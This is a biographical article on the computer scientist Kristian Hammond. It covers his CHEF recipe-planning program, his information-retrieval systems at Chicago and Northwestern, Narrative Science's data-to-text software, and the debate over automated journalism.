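# Kristian Hammond: A Career in Artificial Intelligence, from Yale to Northwestern, Narrative Science and CASMI

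## Yale, Roger Schank and a program that learned from failed recipes

Kristian Hammond, usually called Kris, is an American computer scientist who holds the Bill and Cathy Osborn chair of computer science at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. He entered artificial intelligence as a graduate student at Yale, where he wrote a program that invented recipes and learned from the ones that failed. He later worked on systems that find information for people and on software that writes prose from data. *Kris Hammond*, an entry in Northwestern's guide to faculty experts, lists him as director of the university's master's program in AI and of the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), which studies the harms AI systems cause.

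Northwestern Engineering's *Kristian J. Hammond* lists three degrees, all from Yale. The outline below takes the years of his studies and his Chicago post from The Org's *Kristian Hammond*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, and these dates are less certain than the rest. According to Chicago Booth's *Kristian Hammond*, he founded the Chicago laboratory. Morris (2025), in *Riding the AI Wave*, dates his move to Northwestern to 1998, while Northwestern Engineering's *Kristian Hammond Elected 2023 AAAI Fellow* gives 1999.

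| Date | Career |
|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | Yale University, BA in philosophy |
| 1980–1986 | Yale University, MS and PhD in computer science |
| 1986–1999 | University of Chicago; founds its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
| 1998 or 1999 | Joins the Northwestern faculty |
| January 2010 | Co-founds Narrative Science, a company whose software turns data into text (Salesforce buys it in 2021) |
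| September 2018 | Northwestern's master's program in AI opens, with Hammond as founding director |
| 2022 | Launches CASMI |
| 2023 | Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |

### From philosophy to Schank's group

Hammond planned to go from philosophy to law school and had taken one computer science class. According to Morris, a fellow member of a local science-fiction club suggested that he try working as a programmer, and after nine months he chose computing over law. The club member was Chris Riesbeck, a former doctoral student of Roger Schank, who taught at Yale from 1974 to 1989 and ran one of the best-known AI groups of the period. In his doctoral thesis, *Case-based Planning*, Hammond (1986) credits Riesbeck with introducing him to AI. Schank became Hammond's advisor. Hammond writes in the thesis that he had expected to spend the rest of his days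 at Yale thinking about planning and memory, until Schank "strongly and repeatedly suggested that I finish." In the acknowledgments he also thanks Larry Birnbaum, another of Schank's students, who later co-founded Narrative Science with him, for comments on early versions of the ideas.

Schank's group had begun with language. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalls looking for a way to represent the meaning of a sentence that did not depend on any particular language, partly in the hope of translating by machine. Grammar was not enough. "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" have the same form, and a program can tell them apart only if it has some facts about noses, parks and where people can be. Other cases also required inference. If someone offers you chocolate and you answer that you just had an ice cream cone, you have declined, but to understand that, a program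 has to connect offering with eating, and eating with no longer wanting to eat.

At first the group tried to build such connections link by link, from causes to results, but some cannot be built that way. Nobody can deduce that a man will order and then pay just from the fact that he walked into a restaurant. People expect it because they have been in restaurants. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people keep ready-made sequences of events, called scripts, for such occasions. The group wrote programs that used scripts to fill in what a story leaves out.

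Psychologists then found that people who had read stories about visits to the dentist and visits to the doctor mixed them up afterwards, which is hard to explain if the mind holds a separate script for each. Schank concluded that people must store an event in the same structures they use to understand it, and at several levels: last Tuesday's appointment, dental visits in general, visits to any health professional, and getting an organization to take care of a problem. The particulars of one visit fade, leaving the general pattern and whatever was odd about that day. On this view, a theory of how people think must also be a theory of how they remember.

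In his 1982 book *Dynamic Memory*, Schank argued that people learn when an expectation fails, and that the past episodes they recall at such moments are useful. Hammond applied both ideas to planning.

### Planning as remembering

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by recalling a similar past one and adapting its solution. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gives the example of a two-year-old whose father asks which way to turn at an intersection. The child picks the turn they took the day before, on the way to the supermarket, and explains, "I have a memory: Buy donut." Hammond gives the examples of a surgeon, who adapts earlier operations rather than assembling each one from primitive steps, and an architect, who adapts earlier designs rather than trying every combination of parts for each new client. Case-based planning applies this reasoning to plans of action. In Hammond's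 version, the planner also remembers which plans failed and why.

Most planning programs of the time instead found a plan for each goal separately, merged the plans, and fixed clashes between steps as they came up. Hammond called this approach "create and debug" and objected that such a planner repeats its mistakes because it keeps no record that would let it predict them. He also criticized the quality of the repairs. PANDORA, a planner by Robert Wilensky, could detect that fetching a newspaper in the rain conflicts with the goal of staying dry. It then looked up the standard plan for staying dry and added a raincoat. Hammond pointed out that it would also add a raincoat if it had to go down into a flooded basement. PANDORA could detect the threat to the goal but had no description of its cause, so it could not choose a suitable remedy.

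His alternative was "anticipate and avoid." The planner first checks a new set of goals against its past failures to predict problems. It then looks for an old plan that satisfies as many of the goals as possible and avoids those problems.

### Beef and broccoli

CHEF, the program that implemented the theory, created recipes for Szechwan dishes and soufflés. Users specified the type of dish and the ingredients or tastes they wanted. Cooking suited the theory because one recipe has to satisfy all the requests at once, much as a building or circuit has to meet all its specifications.

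In Hammond's main example, CHEF had three goals: to make a stir-fry, to include beef and to include broccoli. It had no relevant past failures, so it went straight to its stored recipes and found beef with green beans. That recipe met the stir-fry and beef goals exactly and the broccoli goal partly, because green beans and broccoli are both vegetables.

CHEF copied the recipe and replaced the beans with broccoli. Rules attached to individual ingredients, which Hammond called critics, then adjusted the steps. The critic for broccoli added an instruction to chop it. In the finished recipe, the cook marinates shredded beef, stir-fries it for one minute, adds the broccoli, and stir-fries everything for three more minutes. CHEF also listed the qualities the dish should have: tender beef, crisp broccoli, and a savory, salty, sweet and garlicky taste.

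CHEF tested the recipe in a simulator, which went through it one step at a time and applied rules about what each action does to each ingredient. One rule, for instance, counts any solid food as cooked after more than two minutes of stir-frying. CHEF then compared the simulated dish with its list and found that the beef was tender but the broccoli was soggy.

CHEF worked backward through the simulator's rules, answering a fixed series of seven questions about the failure. The broccoli had gone soggy because there were 4.8 teaspoons of liquid in the pan. The liquid came from the beef, during the same stir-fry step that was supposed to crisp the broccoli. The liquid served no purpose, but the step that produced it also made the beef tender and the dish savory, so CHEF could not simply drop the step.

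These answers picked out one of about twenty general descriptions of how a plan can go wrong. Hammond borrowed a term of Schank's for them, Thematic Organization Packets. The one that fitted here covers any case where a side effect of one action spoils a condition that another action needs at the same moment. There is nothing about food in it. Under each description CHEF kept the repairs suited to that kind of trouble, and here there were three:

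- split the combined step into separate ones;
- find another way of doing the first action that lacks the side effect;
- add something that removes the side effect as it arises.

Had the liquid been wanted, for a sauce say, CHEF would have arrived at a different description, with repairs that left the liquid alone.

CHEF looked for a way to carry out each of the three but found one only for the first. In the repaired recipe, the cook stir-fries the broccoli alone for three minutes and takes it out, stir-fries the beef for three minutes, then returns the broccoli to the pan for a final half minute.

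Hammond also wanted CHEF to repair the knowledge that had allowed the bad recipe. The program used its explanation of the failure to identify which of the original requests had caused the problem, then generalized each as far as its rules allowed. The rule about liquid reads "Meat sweats when it is stir-fried," so beef became any meat. Broccoli became any vegetable that should be crisp. From then on, a request for a stir-fry containing both would trigger a warning. CHEF also stored a warning about liquid seasonings with crisp vegetables, a problem it had inferred from the same rules but never encountered.

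CHEF stored the repaired recipe in memory under both the goals it satisfied and the problem it avoided. It kept the recipe in full detail and generalized only the labels used to find it. Hammond reasoned that a specific recipe is no harder to adapt than a vague one, and is much better when someone asks for the same dish again. CHEF therefore relied on the labels to find the right recipe. Prasangsit (1999), summarizing *Case-Based Planning: Viewing Planning as a Memory Task*, the 1989 book that followed the thesis, reports that Hammond said a memory with no way to find its contents is as useless as a library without a card catalogue.

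The test of all this was a request for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas. The warning went off before CHEF had looked at a single recipe. CHEF added "avoid this failure" to its list of goals, and so retrieved the beef and broccoli. Hammond notes that it passed over a recipe for chicken and green beans, which looked more like the request but offered no protection against soggy vegetables. The new dish cooked the snow peas first, set them aside and returned them at the end, and CHEF never had to go through the failure again. (It also has the cook chop the snow peas into chunks, apparently a leftover from the broccoli.)

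### Soufflés, duck and shrimp

Other dishes tested other parts of the theory. A strawberry soufflé fell because of the juice in the fruit, and CHEF repaired it with extra egg white. CHEF's explanation blamed the liquid rather than the strawberries, so the warning also applied to a soufflé with kirsch, a cherry brandy. Experience could also mislead the program. Working only from strawberry soufflés, CHEF kept the extra egg white in a chocolate one, which came out dry.

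Some failures came from a single ingredient rather than a clash between steps. Duck dumplings turned out greasy, so CHEF attached a new critic to duck that called for removing the fat first. When a user later asked for duck with pasta, CHEF predicted the grease but had no pasta recipe that dealt with it, so it adapted a pork one and applied the critic in advance. A shrimp recipe stopped partway because CHEF had put the shelling after the marinating, and under the simulator's rules slippery shrimp can't be shelled. Fish with peanuts took several rounds to fix. Salt for the nuts brought out an iodine taste in the fish, and more rice wine hid the taste but ruined the texture, so CHEF finally replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger.

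Hammond thought CHEF learned better than most programs of the day, which looked for features that a series of examples had in common. Patrick Winston's program learned what an arch was from a series of arches and near misses chosen by a tutor. Michael Lebowitz's IPP, which read news stories about terrorism, generalized that every IRA bombing killed two people, because the stories it had read all happened to report two deaths. CHEF needed only one failure and no tutor, because it had an explanation of what caused the failure and ignored details that played no part in it, such as the color of the strawberries.

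### How far the result goes

Hammond, though, had written the rules CHEF used to explain its failures. They were the same rules the simulator had used to produce those failures, so the program could always explain what went wrong, as Hammond states plainly in his thesis. A real kitchen offers no such guarantee. In a sense CHEF had contained the fact about meat and liquid from the start, but the part that altered recipes never consulted it. Hammond's answer is that the simulation stood for actually cooking the dish, and that the planner was supposed to learn about the world by acting in it. He also thought explanation took too much work to attempt except after a failure. Both points are reasonable, but they leave the achievement narrower than "learning from experience" suggests. CHEF showed that anticipation, retrieval, repair and storage could work together and that one failure could improve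 later plans. The experiment could not show whether CHEF would have learned in a world whose causes nobody had written down for it.

CHEF was also a small experiment. It started with ten recipes and created twenty-one more. Hammond chose the requests, some to cause problems and others to test what CHEF had learned from them, and left out dishes that were only minor variations. The simulator evaluated every dish. He had also written the rules for changing recipes by hand, for each type of dish and each class of ingredient, so applying CHEF to another subject would have required a new set. With about thirty recipes in memory, finding the right old case, which he considered the central problem, never became very hard. Some later planners relied less on handwritten rules. PRIAR, by Subbarao Kambhampati and James Hendler, stored a plan's causal structure along with its steps and used that structure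 to fit the plan to a new problem.

The wider research program that CHEF belonged to lost ground for related reasons. Lohr writes in *In memoriam*, a 2023 obituary of Schank, that Schank's ideas were impractical to implement on the slow and expensive computers of the time, and that progress eventually came from statistical pattern-matching rather than from teaching computers to reason as people do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn how to continue a text from enormous amounts of writing. Hammond told Lohr that they "can do amazing things, but they need to be steered," and that Schank's work "now has the partner technology, in large language models, to become real." He expected this to be part of Schank's legacy.

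## Information-finding systems at Chicago and Northwestern

According to Morris, Hammond set up the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Chicago in the late 1980s. By the mid-1990s he had turned from programs that make plans to programs that help people find information. A second group, the Intelligent Information Laboratory, or InfoLab, formed at Chicago around that work. Hammond and his co-authors were listing it as their affiliation on papers by 1997. It probably existed a year earlier, since *Entree Chicago Recommendation Data* (Burke, 2000) gives the original web address of the group's restaurant guide as an "infolab" page at the university and includes usage records from September 1996.

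The InfoLab moved to Northwestern with Hammond. Sources give two different years for the move, but 1999 is more likely, since Hammond gives that year himself in *My Northwestern Direction* (2016), an essay for the alumni magazine, and The Org narrows it to September. In the essay, he explains that he wanted to work with people in other fields, and that some institutions might have considered such work too applied.

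### A restaurant like this one, but cheaper

At Chicago, Hammond worked with Robin Burke and Benjamin Young on what they called FindMe systems. *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1996) describes these as "tour guides" to large collections of data. One of them, RentMe, helped people look for apartments in Chicago. Users looked at an example, said what was wrong with it and got another, so they did not have to spell out everything they wanted.

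Entree, which went online in the summer of 1996, did this for Chicago restaurants. A visitor could name Patina in Los Angeles, ask for something similar in Chicago, and then ask for a place that was nicer or less expensive.

*The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999), which describes a commercial successor for online shops, explains the method. The program retrieves a large set of candidates and sorts them by similarity to the example. If the user has clicked "nicer," it first discards every candidate whose niceness score is no higher than the example's.

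Similarity is hard to define because it depends on the goal. Burke points out that a shoe is similar to a hammer if you need something to bang with, but not if you need to pull out nails. The group therefore wrote a separate measure of similarity for each goal a diner might have and ranked the goals, with cuisine first, then price, quality and atmosphere. Entree sorted the candidates into groups by cuisine, then sorted each group by price, and so on through the list. A restaurant with a closer match on cuisine therefore always ranked higher, however poorly it matched on the rest. Burke defends putting cuisine first by arguing that a high-quality French restaurant is not really comparable to a high-quality burger joint. But the developers chose the order by intuition, and he later concluded that different users might need different orders.

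Entree also needed facts about restaurants. Burke (2002), in *Hybrid Recommender Systems*, gives two examples: Thai food is a kind of Asian food, and a quiet place with an ocean view suits a romantic dinner. Because people had entered such facts in advance, Entree could make sensible suggestions to a first-time user. Systems that learn from ratings need a history first, and may keep recommending steakhouses for some time to a customer who has become a vegetarian. But they can discover that people who like free jazz also like avant-garde classical music, a connection that a system like Entree can make only if somebody has entered it.

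The evidence that FindMe worked is thin. Burke reports informal evaluations in which users agreed that the results resembled what they had started from. He also found that adding a component that learned from other users improved Entree's recommendations, so the hand-entered knowledge was incomplete. The original method did not scale easily either. It suited a small collection held in memory, but on a commercial database a single request sometimes took more than ten minutes until Burke redesigned the retrieval step.

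Entree kept the first half of case-based reasoning, recalling a similar case. CHEF, the recipe program from Hammond's thesis, also altered the recalled case to fit the new request. A restaurant can't be altered that way, so Entree responded to a complaint by retrieving again. Entree also had no counterpart to CHEF's memory of failures.

### Matching questions to old answers

FAQ Finder applied the same idea to text. Usenet discussion groups, a forerunner of web forums, had compiled files of frequently asked questions so that newcomers would not keep repeating them. These files were little help to someone who had one question about table saws and did not want to follow a woodworking group. FAQ Finder, a joint project with DePaul University, took a question in ordinary English, looked for a similar stored question and returned its answer. A 1995 paper called the system "a case-based approach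 to knowledge navigation."

The fullest account comes from Burke, Hammond and colleagues, in *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System*, a 1997 paper. A standard retrieval program called SMART first listed the most relevant files, and the user chose one. FAQ Finder then gave each question-and-answer pair in that file three scores:

- **Word statistics.** Each word in a pair received the weight *n* × log(*M*/*m*), where *n* is how often it occurs in the pair, *m* is the number of pairs that contain it and *M* is the number of pairs in the file. A word that appears in every pair gets zero. FAQ Finder treated the weights as a vector and measured the angle between that vector and the one for the user's question.
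- **Word meaning.** WordNet, a database of English words, links each word to its synonyms and to more general terms. "Ex-husband" is one link from "ex-spouse," which scored 0.32, and two links from "ex-wife," which scored 0.24. FAQ Finder took the best match for each word of the user's question and averaged the results.
- **Coverage.** This was the percentage of the user's words that had any match at all.

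The final score was a weighted average of the three. Word meaning mattered because the texts were so short. For example, someone asking how to get an ex-spouse's debts off a credit report might need the answer to a question about getting credit after an ex-husband ran up debts. WordNet could link "ex-spouse" to "ex-husband".

WordNet could not connect "How do I reboot my system?" with "What do I do when my computer crashes?" Making that connection requires the knowledge that people reboot computers after a crash. CHEF had relied on causal rules of this kind for a single subject, but FAQ Finder had to cover every topic on Usenet. Burke and colleagues left causal reasoning out because they decided it would be too slow for a website and would require far too much hand-entered knowledge.

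They also tried using grammar, with little success. One program for labeling parts of speech didn't recognize "reboot" and labeled it a noun, which led it to label "faster" a noun too in "How do I reboot faster?" The group then wrote its own parser, which produced an analysis for 80% of users' questions but made no significant difference to the results. Sorting questions by type also failed, because people can ask the same thing with different types of question, such as how often to change a motorcycle's oil or what the proper interval is.

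The group's main test used 241 questions that people at the University of Chicago had typed into the system between May and December 1996. The group read through the files and found that they answered 138 of the questions but not the other 103. The table shows how often FAQ Finder's results, normally a list of five, included a right answer when one existed.

| Scoring method | Right answer found |
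|---|---|
| All three scores combined | 67% |
| Word statistics alone | 58% |
| Word meaning alone | 55% |
| Random choice from the file | 39% |
| Coverage alone | 36% |

Statistics and meaning each did better than chance, and combining them did better still, at 67%. That score is less impressive given that random choice scored 39%, and it measures only the second step. In the first step, SMART ranked the correct file among its top five 88% of the time. If the two steps fail independently and users always pick the right file when they see it, the whole system would have answered about 59% of the answerable questions.

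FAQ Finder did worse when there was no answer to find, as was the case for more than two-fifths of the test questions. For most of these questions, it returned wrong answers with high scores. Raising the minimum score screened out some of the wrong answers but also removed correct ones. The group proposed running a deeper analysis on only the few results that FAQ Finder was about to display, where the extra work would be feasible.

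A later paper, *Answering Questions for an Organization Online* (Kulyukin, Hammond and Burke, 1998), describes programs that used knowledge of an organization's structure to answer its clients' questions. When a Northwestern system called Q&A could not match a question, it sent the question to a suitable expert and stored the reply for the next person who asked.

### Searching before anyone asks

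Hammond and Jay Budzik, a graduate student, built Watson at Northwestern. The program, which is unrelated to IBM's later system of the same name, ran alongside Microsoft Word or a web browser and used the text of the open document to find related material without waiting for a request.

Around 2000, Budzik and Hammond wrote *User Interactions with Everyday Applications as Context for Just-in-time Information Access*, which starts from the fact that the average search query was 2.21 words long. Their example is the query "information about cats." A veterinary student writing about animal cancer probably wants feline tumors, a contractor preparing a bid wants Caterpillar machinery, and a child with a school paper on Egypt wants cat mummies. The search engine receives the same words from all three, but the document each person has open would show what they meant.

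Watson turned the document into a query by removing common words such as "the" and weighting the rest. Each occurrence of a word added 1 + 0.2*N*²/*p*² to that word's total, where *N* is the number of words left and *p* is the position of the occurrence, so early words counted for more. Emphasized words, such as those in headings, counted double. An occurrence added only 1 if it was in a list or small print, or if its weight exceeded the count of the document's most frequent word. Watson put the top twenty words back in their original order, sent them to search engines and removed near-duplicates from the results.

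Users could also type a query, which Watson added to the one it had built. A user who typed "toy" while viewing a construction equipment dealer's page, for example, would get companies that sell model construction equipment. Watson could also detect an address and offer a map, or use the caption of a missing picture to search for an image.

In the first comparison, six computer science graduate students chose web pages and used the search engine AltaVista to look for similar ones, in a total of 19 trials. On average, 3 of their top 10 results were relevant. Watson, also using AltaVista, averaged 5 and equaled or beat the student in 15 trials. In another test, one volunteer rated recommendations for 15 bookmarked pages. Watson averaged more than 7 relevant results out of 10, against 4 for the commercial service Alexa. By then Watson was also searching Google, and Budzik and Hammond warn that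 the comparison cannot show whose algorithm was better.

The students had complained that they did not know what "relevant" meant. One of the test pages was Yahoo's front page, and it is hard to say what would be relevant to that. So the group ran a different experiment, reported in *Beyond Similarity* (Budzik, Hammond and colleagues, 2000). Six researchers each supplied the last paper they had written. They rated the 74 documents that Watson found on two five-point scales, one for similarity to the paper and one for usefulness in writing it.

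On average, nearly half of the documents were similar and only a quarter were useful. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.51, so similarity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in usefulness. Budzik and colleagues write that every researcher found at least one useful document, although their table shows none for one of the six. The exact figures mean little with so few people, but the gap was wide enough to make the group question its assumption that helpful documents resemble what the user is already reading. A very similar article may add nothing if it makes the same point.

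They responded with Point/Counterpoint, a version of Watson for people writing opinion pieces. If a draft cited Karl Marx on the economy, the program ran Watson's usual query and then a second one with Adam Smith's name in place of Marx's, so that the writer saw both sides. The system again needed some knowledge of the subject, and the researchers again had to supply it by hand, by writing lists of opposing thinkers. They hoped to collect such pairs automatically by searching the web for phrases like "unlike X, Y believes Z."

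Another extension, I2I, looked for people working on similar documents. In *Supporting Online Resource Discovery in the Context of Ongoing Tasks* (2002), Budzik, Bradshaw and colleagues imagine two high school students in different parts of the country, both writing about pesticides. I2I would compare their documents, find them similar and show each student the other's screen name.

### Posts at Northwestern

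Hammond co-directed the InfoLab at Northwestern with Larry Birnbaum, who co-wrote the Point/Counterpoint work. He now directs the Cognition, Creativity, and Communication (C3) Lab, which works on language generation and machine learning and studies how AI affects society.

In 2018 he became the first Bill and Cathy Osborn Professor of Computer Science. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Kristian Hammond Named Inaugural Osborn Professor*, he was also leading CS+X, an initiative to combine computer science with other fields, and the university planned to hire ten professors for it jointly with other disciplines. He directs the master's program in AI, which teaches the technical side along with the settings in which people will use the systems. He told Morris that a professor's job is to help students learn to think and to break problems into parts, rather than to stand in a classroom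 answering questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him as one of its 11 fellows for 2023, an honor for sustained contributions that usually span at least ten years.

He has also worked for years with Medill, Northwestern's journalism school, and Kellogg's *Speaker Bios* (2019) lists him as a professor of both computer science and journalism. His projects with the Knight Lab include tools for checking facts and answering questions about the news. Another project there, Watch Me Work, draws search queries from whatever the user is writing, as Watson did. The collaboration with Medill also produced the prototype from which Narrative Science grew.

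## Narrative Science: turning data into written stories

The prototype was StatsMonkey, a program that wrote reports of baseball games. It began in spring 2009 as one of five student projects in a class that Hammond and Birnbaum taught with two Medill professors, Rich Gordon and Jeremy Gilbert. John Templon, Nick Allen and Tian Huang from Medill and Thu Cung from the engineering school wrote the first version, according to Gordon (2009) in *Machine-Generated News a Threat to Journalists?*. Templon was a sportswriter with a physics background and Allen was a computer scientist turned journalist, according to Levin in *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business*. Templon and Allen stayed on at the InfoLab as paid interns, rebuilt the code and added more kinds of story.

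StatsMonkey needed only a game's box score (the standard table of its statistics) and play-by-play record to produce a headline and a story under the byline "The Machine." It also picked a photo of the player it rated most important. Baseball was a good place to start because, as the Tow Center's *How Automated Journalism Works* points out, the sport has plentiful data and models that recalculate each team's chance of winning during the game.

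### From data to an angle

Hammond, Birnbaum, Allen and Templon applied for a patent on the method in May 2010. The patent, *System and method for using data and angles* (Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues, 2013), describes a program that selects all its content before generating any text.

The program first computes derived features, which are facts that the data imply but do not list. It uses three main ones for baseball. Game score rates how well each player did. Win probability estimates how likely each team is to win from a given situation, based on past games. The program looks for plays that change this number sharply, above all those that turn the expected loser into the favorite, and treats them as turning points. Leverage index measures how much a play could have changed the result, so the program can also use it to find missed opportunities, such as a strikeout with several runners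 on base. In business, a derived feature might be a company's move from loss to profit, or the gap between its profits and the median analyst's forecast. The program can also take an unusual value as a sign that a story is worth writing.

The next step uses angles, which are stored story patterns with conditions attached but no wording of their own. "Come-from-behind victory" could apply to any contest, "beat expectations" to almost anything that changes over time, and "pitcher's duel" only to baseball. The angle of a heroic effort that comes to nothing requires data showing an exceptional performance by a player whose team lost. Angles serve much the same purpose as the general descriptions of failure in CHEF.

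Several angles may fit the same game. Each has an importance value, for example from 1 to 10, either fixed or calculated from the data. The program uses these values to choose between angles that exclude each other and to order the rest. If two rival angles have nearly equal values, a more elaborate version can use both and report, for instance, that a game looked like a rout until the losing side nearly came back.

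The program then attaches facts to each angle. Usually these are the facts that met the angle's conditions, but sometimes it has to search for them. For example, a high game score identifies the best player without showing what the player did, so that angle comes with a ranked list of good plays to look for. The program can drop an angle if a more important one already covers all its facts. It includes some facts by convention, such as those about the starting pitcher, whom a baseball report always has to cover. It can also look up background, such as a player's home runs so far that season.

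In the last step, a routine supplies phrases for each kind of angle and fact, with alternatives so that the stories vary. The phrases can also favor one side's readers, so the same game can be described as a come-from-behind victory or a heartbreaking defeat.

### An invented game

The following game is an illustration. Its teams, players, probabilities, conditions and importance values are all fictional.

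| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lakeside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Harbor's starting pitcher, Doyle, struck out nine batters and allowed one run in eight innings. Harbor loaded the bases in the eighth but did not score. In the ninth, with Doyle out of the game, Lakeside's Ruiz hit a three-run home run that ended the game.

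Before that hit Lakeside had a 20% chance of winning, and after it 100%. No other play moved the number by as much as 80 points, so this is the turning point. Doyle has the highest game score on either team, and Harbor's failure in the eighth has a high leverage index. The program now tests its angles:

| Angle | Condition | Met? | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come-from-behind win | Winner's chance once fell below 25% | Yes | 9 |
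| Last-moment win | Final play put the winner ahead | Yes | 7 |
| Great effort in defeat | Best player was on the losing team | Yes | 6 |
| Missed chance | Loser failed on a high-leverage play | Yes | 4 |
| Rout | Margin of seven runs or more | No | – |

The last-moment win rests entirely on Ruiz's home run, which the comeback angle already includes, so the program drops it. If the user has asked for three sentences, the missed chance goes too. The result might read:

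> Ruiz hit a three-run homer in the ninth inning as Lakeside beat Harbor 4–3. Lakeside had trailed since the first. The loss wasted a strong start by Doyle, who struck out nine and allowed one run in eight innings.

Every statement comes from the data, so the program can't explain why Harbor took Doyle out, though a reader might well want to know.

### The company and Quill

Stuart Frankel, a former executive of the advertising company DoubleClick, had been advising the InfoLab. According to Hired's *Narrative Science*, a company profile on a recruitment site, he worked with Hammond and Birnbaum to raise the first funding and licensed the technology from Northwestern. The three founded Narrative Science in January 2010. Hammond took leave from the university and served as chief technology officer. By 2015 he was chief scientist and Birnbaum was chief scientific advisor.

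One of the first customers was the Big Ten Network, a college sports channel. Scorekeepers emailed their data to the company and a story appeared online within minutes, according to Nieman Reports. Forbes used the software for previews of corporate earnings, including one that began with the statement that Wall Street was "high on Wells Fargo." When Lever (2012) interviewed Hammond for the news agency AFP in *New reporter?*, the company had 40 clients and had written reports on 370,000 Little League games in the past year. Hammond described the company as "two-thirds engineering and one-third journalism."

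The sports site Deadspin came across a college baseball recap that had buried a no-hitter, a rare game in which a pitcher allows no hits. Deadspin assumed that a machine had written it, but the writer was human. Hammond said in WBEZ's *‘Robot Journalist’ Out-Writes Human Sports Reporter* that Narrative Science got the statistics from the school and ran them through its own software, which put the no-hitter in the headline and the lead. The company already knew what the story should have been about, so this was more a demonstration than a test, though a rule that checks every game for a no-hitter will not overlook one on a busy night.

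The company's main product, Quill, relied on an ontology, a hand-built description of the things in a subject and how they relate. For baseball, these included pitchers, hitters, balls, strikes and runs, with a choice of terms for each interaction between them. Hammond called this an "old-school AI" strategy in an interview for *Algorithmic Authors*, a 2015 article in Communications of the ACM. He considered finding what mattered in the numbers a harder problem than turning them into language. Quill had also begun to use some text as input. It could take another outlet's headline about an executive's hiring or firing and relate it to later movements in the stock of the executive's company.

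By then most of the company's business was outside the news. Northwestern University's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*, which reproduces part of a February 2016 newspaper article, reports that the company had 80 employees and 70 customers, mainly in fields such as financial services and consulting. Customers such as Credit Suisse, USAA and Deloitte used the software for reports explaining investment portfolios, trading records and market statistics. News publishers were short of money, and large firms had a lot of data to explain. Hammond recalled in the article that the founders at first avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it was "still in disrepute."

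In 2019 the company's main product became Lexio, a new program that connected to an organization's data, ran its own queries and wrote up the results. Tableau, a maker of data-visualization software that had been a partner of Narrative Science since 2016, announced its purchase of the company on December 15, 2021 (*Bringing insights to the masses*, 2021). TechTarget reported that the formal buyer was Tableau's parent company, Salesforce, and that the plan was to fold Narrative Science into Tableau.

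Tableau reworked the technology into Data Stories, a feature that wrote summaries of charts, and released it in June 2022. It retired the feature in January 2025, citing advances in language technology. A notice on Tableau's help pages directs users to Tableau Pulse, a newer AI product.

### Two forecasts

Hammond made his best-known prediction in *The New York Times* in September 2011. Someone in the media business had suggested that a computer program might win a Pulitzer Prize within 20 years, but Hammond expected it sooner. Adams (2011), in *Narrative Science in the NYT*, quotes him: "In five years, a computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize." He added, "and I'll be damned if it's not our technology."

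No program won the prize within the five years, and by February 2016 Hammond was already describing it as a more distant goal. A good reason for the failure is that prize-winning journalism often depends on finding out things that nobody has recorded. Quill started from records, so better prose would not have been enough.

In April 2012, Northwestern University's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012) reported Hammond's second forecast, that in 15 years "more than 90 percent of news will be written by computers." The wording is the university's paraphrase of his estimate. It implies a date of April 2027, which is a few months away.

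Whether this forecast comes true depends heavily on what counts as news. Counting every item equally favors Hammond, since one company could produce 370,000 Little League reports in a year. Its competitor Automated Insights had produced more than a billion pieces by 2015, though these included car descriptions and marketing copy. Most such reports have very few readers, and Hammond liked to talk of stories for "an audience of one." If items were weighted by their readership or by the work that goes into them, the machine-written share would be much smaller. In 2019, about halfway to the deadline, The Conversation cited estimates that AI could automate only about 15% of a reporter's job and 9% of an editor's. Both the estimates and the forecast predate ChatGPT. If machines come to write most of the news, large language models will probably be the main reason, and Hammond would have been right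 about the outcome but with a different technology in mind.

### Would it replace journalists?

Sportswriters objected to StatsMonkey as soon as they heard of it. Andrew Greiner of NBC Chicago wrote that sports reporters could soon be obsolete. Rick Green of the *Hartford Courant* asked whether something is lost when no reporter is at the game to talk to players and notice what they don't say.

Hammond said in Nieman Reports that the company wanted "to augment what is out there rather than to replace" it. The software could cover games that no newspaper could afford to send a reporter to. Northwestern's student paper reported on only about a quarter of the university's baseball games. He also said that journalists covered about 350 of the 6,000 publicly held companies in the United States, and that computers could write about many of the others.

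Gordon, who had helped teach the class, similarly argued that StatsMonkey could write the routine report the moment a game ended and free the reporter to go down to the locker room for interviews. But he conceded to sportswriters that if a computer can write their game story, at some point it will. A commenter who had been laid off from a newspaper replied that the program would instead "free publishers to free reporters from their jobs."

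Hammond's reply works well for Little League, where there was no reporter to replace, but less well for work that people already did, such as routine earnings stories. Gordon's argument depends on publishers spending the time they save on more reporting, and the software gives them no reason to do so. The media analyst Ken Doctor told Lever that automation bore directly on "the cost economics of journalism" at a time when news companies were under intense financial pressure. None of these people offered a count of jobs lost or gained, so their exchange doesn't show how large the risk was. The same question applies to the analysts who used to write reports by hand for the company's later customers.

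### Pairing language models with computed facts

A program like StatsMonkey makes fairly predictable errors. It omits anything missing from its data. Gordon's example is a 2003 Chicago Cubs playoff game in which a fan caught a ball that a fielder might otherwise have caught for an out. Everyone remembered the play, but the box score had no entry for it. Injuries and weather can also be missing. "If it's not in the data, we can't say anything about it," Hammond told Lever. If a scorekeeper enters a wrong number, the program repeats it. Badly chosen importance values can make it emphasize the wrong things, and a careless stock phrase can overstate a result. But an engineer can trace each of these errors to an entry or a rule and correct it.

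A large language model doesn't need a library of angles or phrases, and it can also work from interviews and notes. But it writes by continuing text, and because game reports usually contain strikeout totals and key plays, it may make these up if it isn't given them. Given a large table, it may pick the wrong rows or do the wrong calculation, and the resulting sentence will read as smoothly as a correct one.

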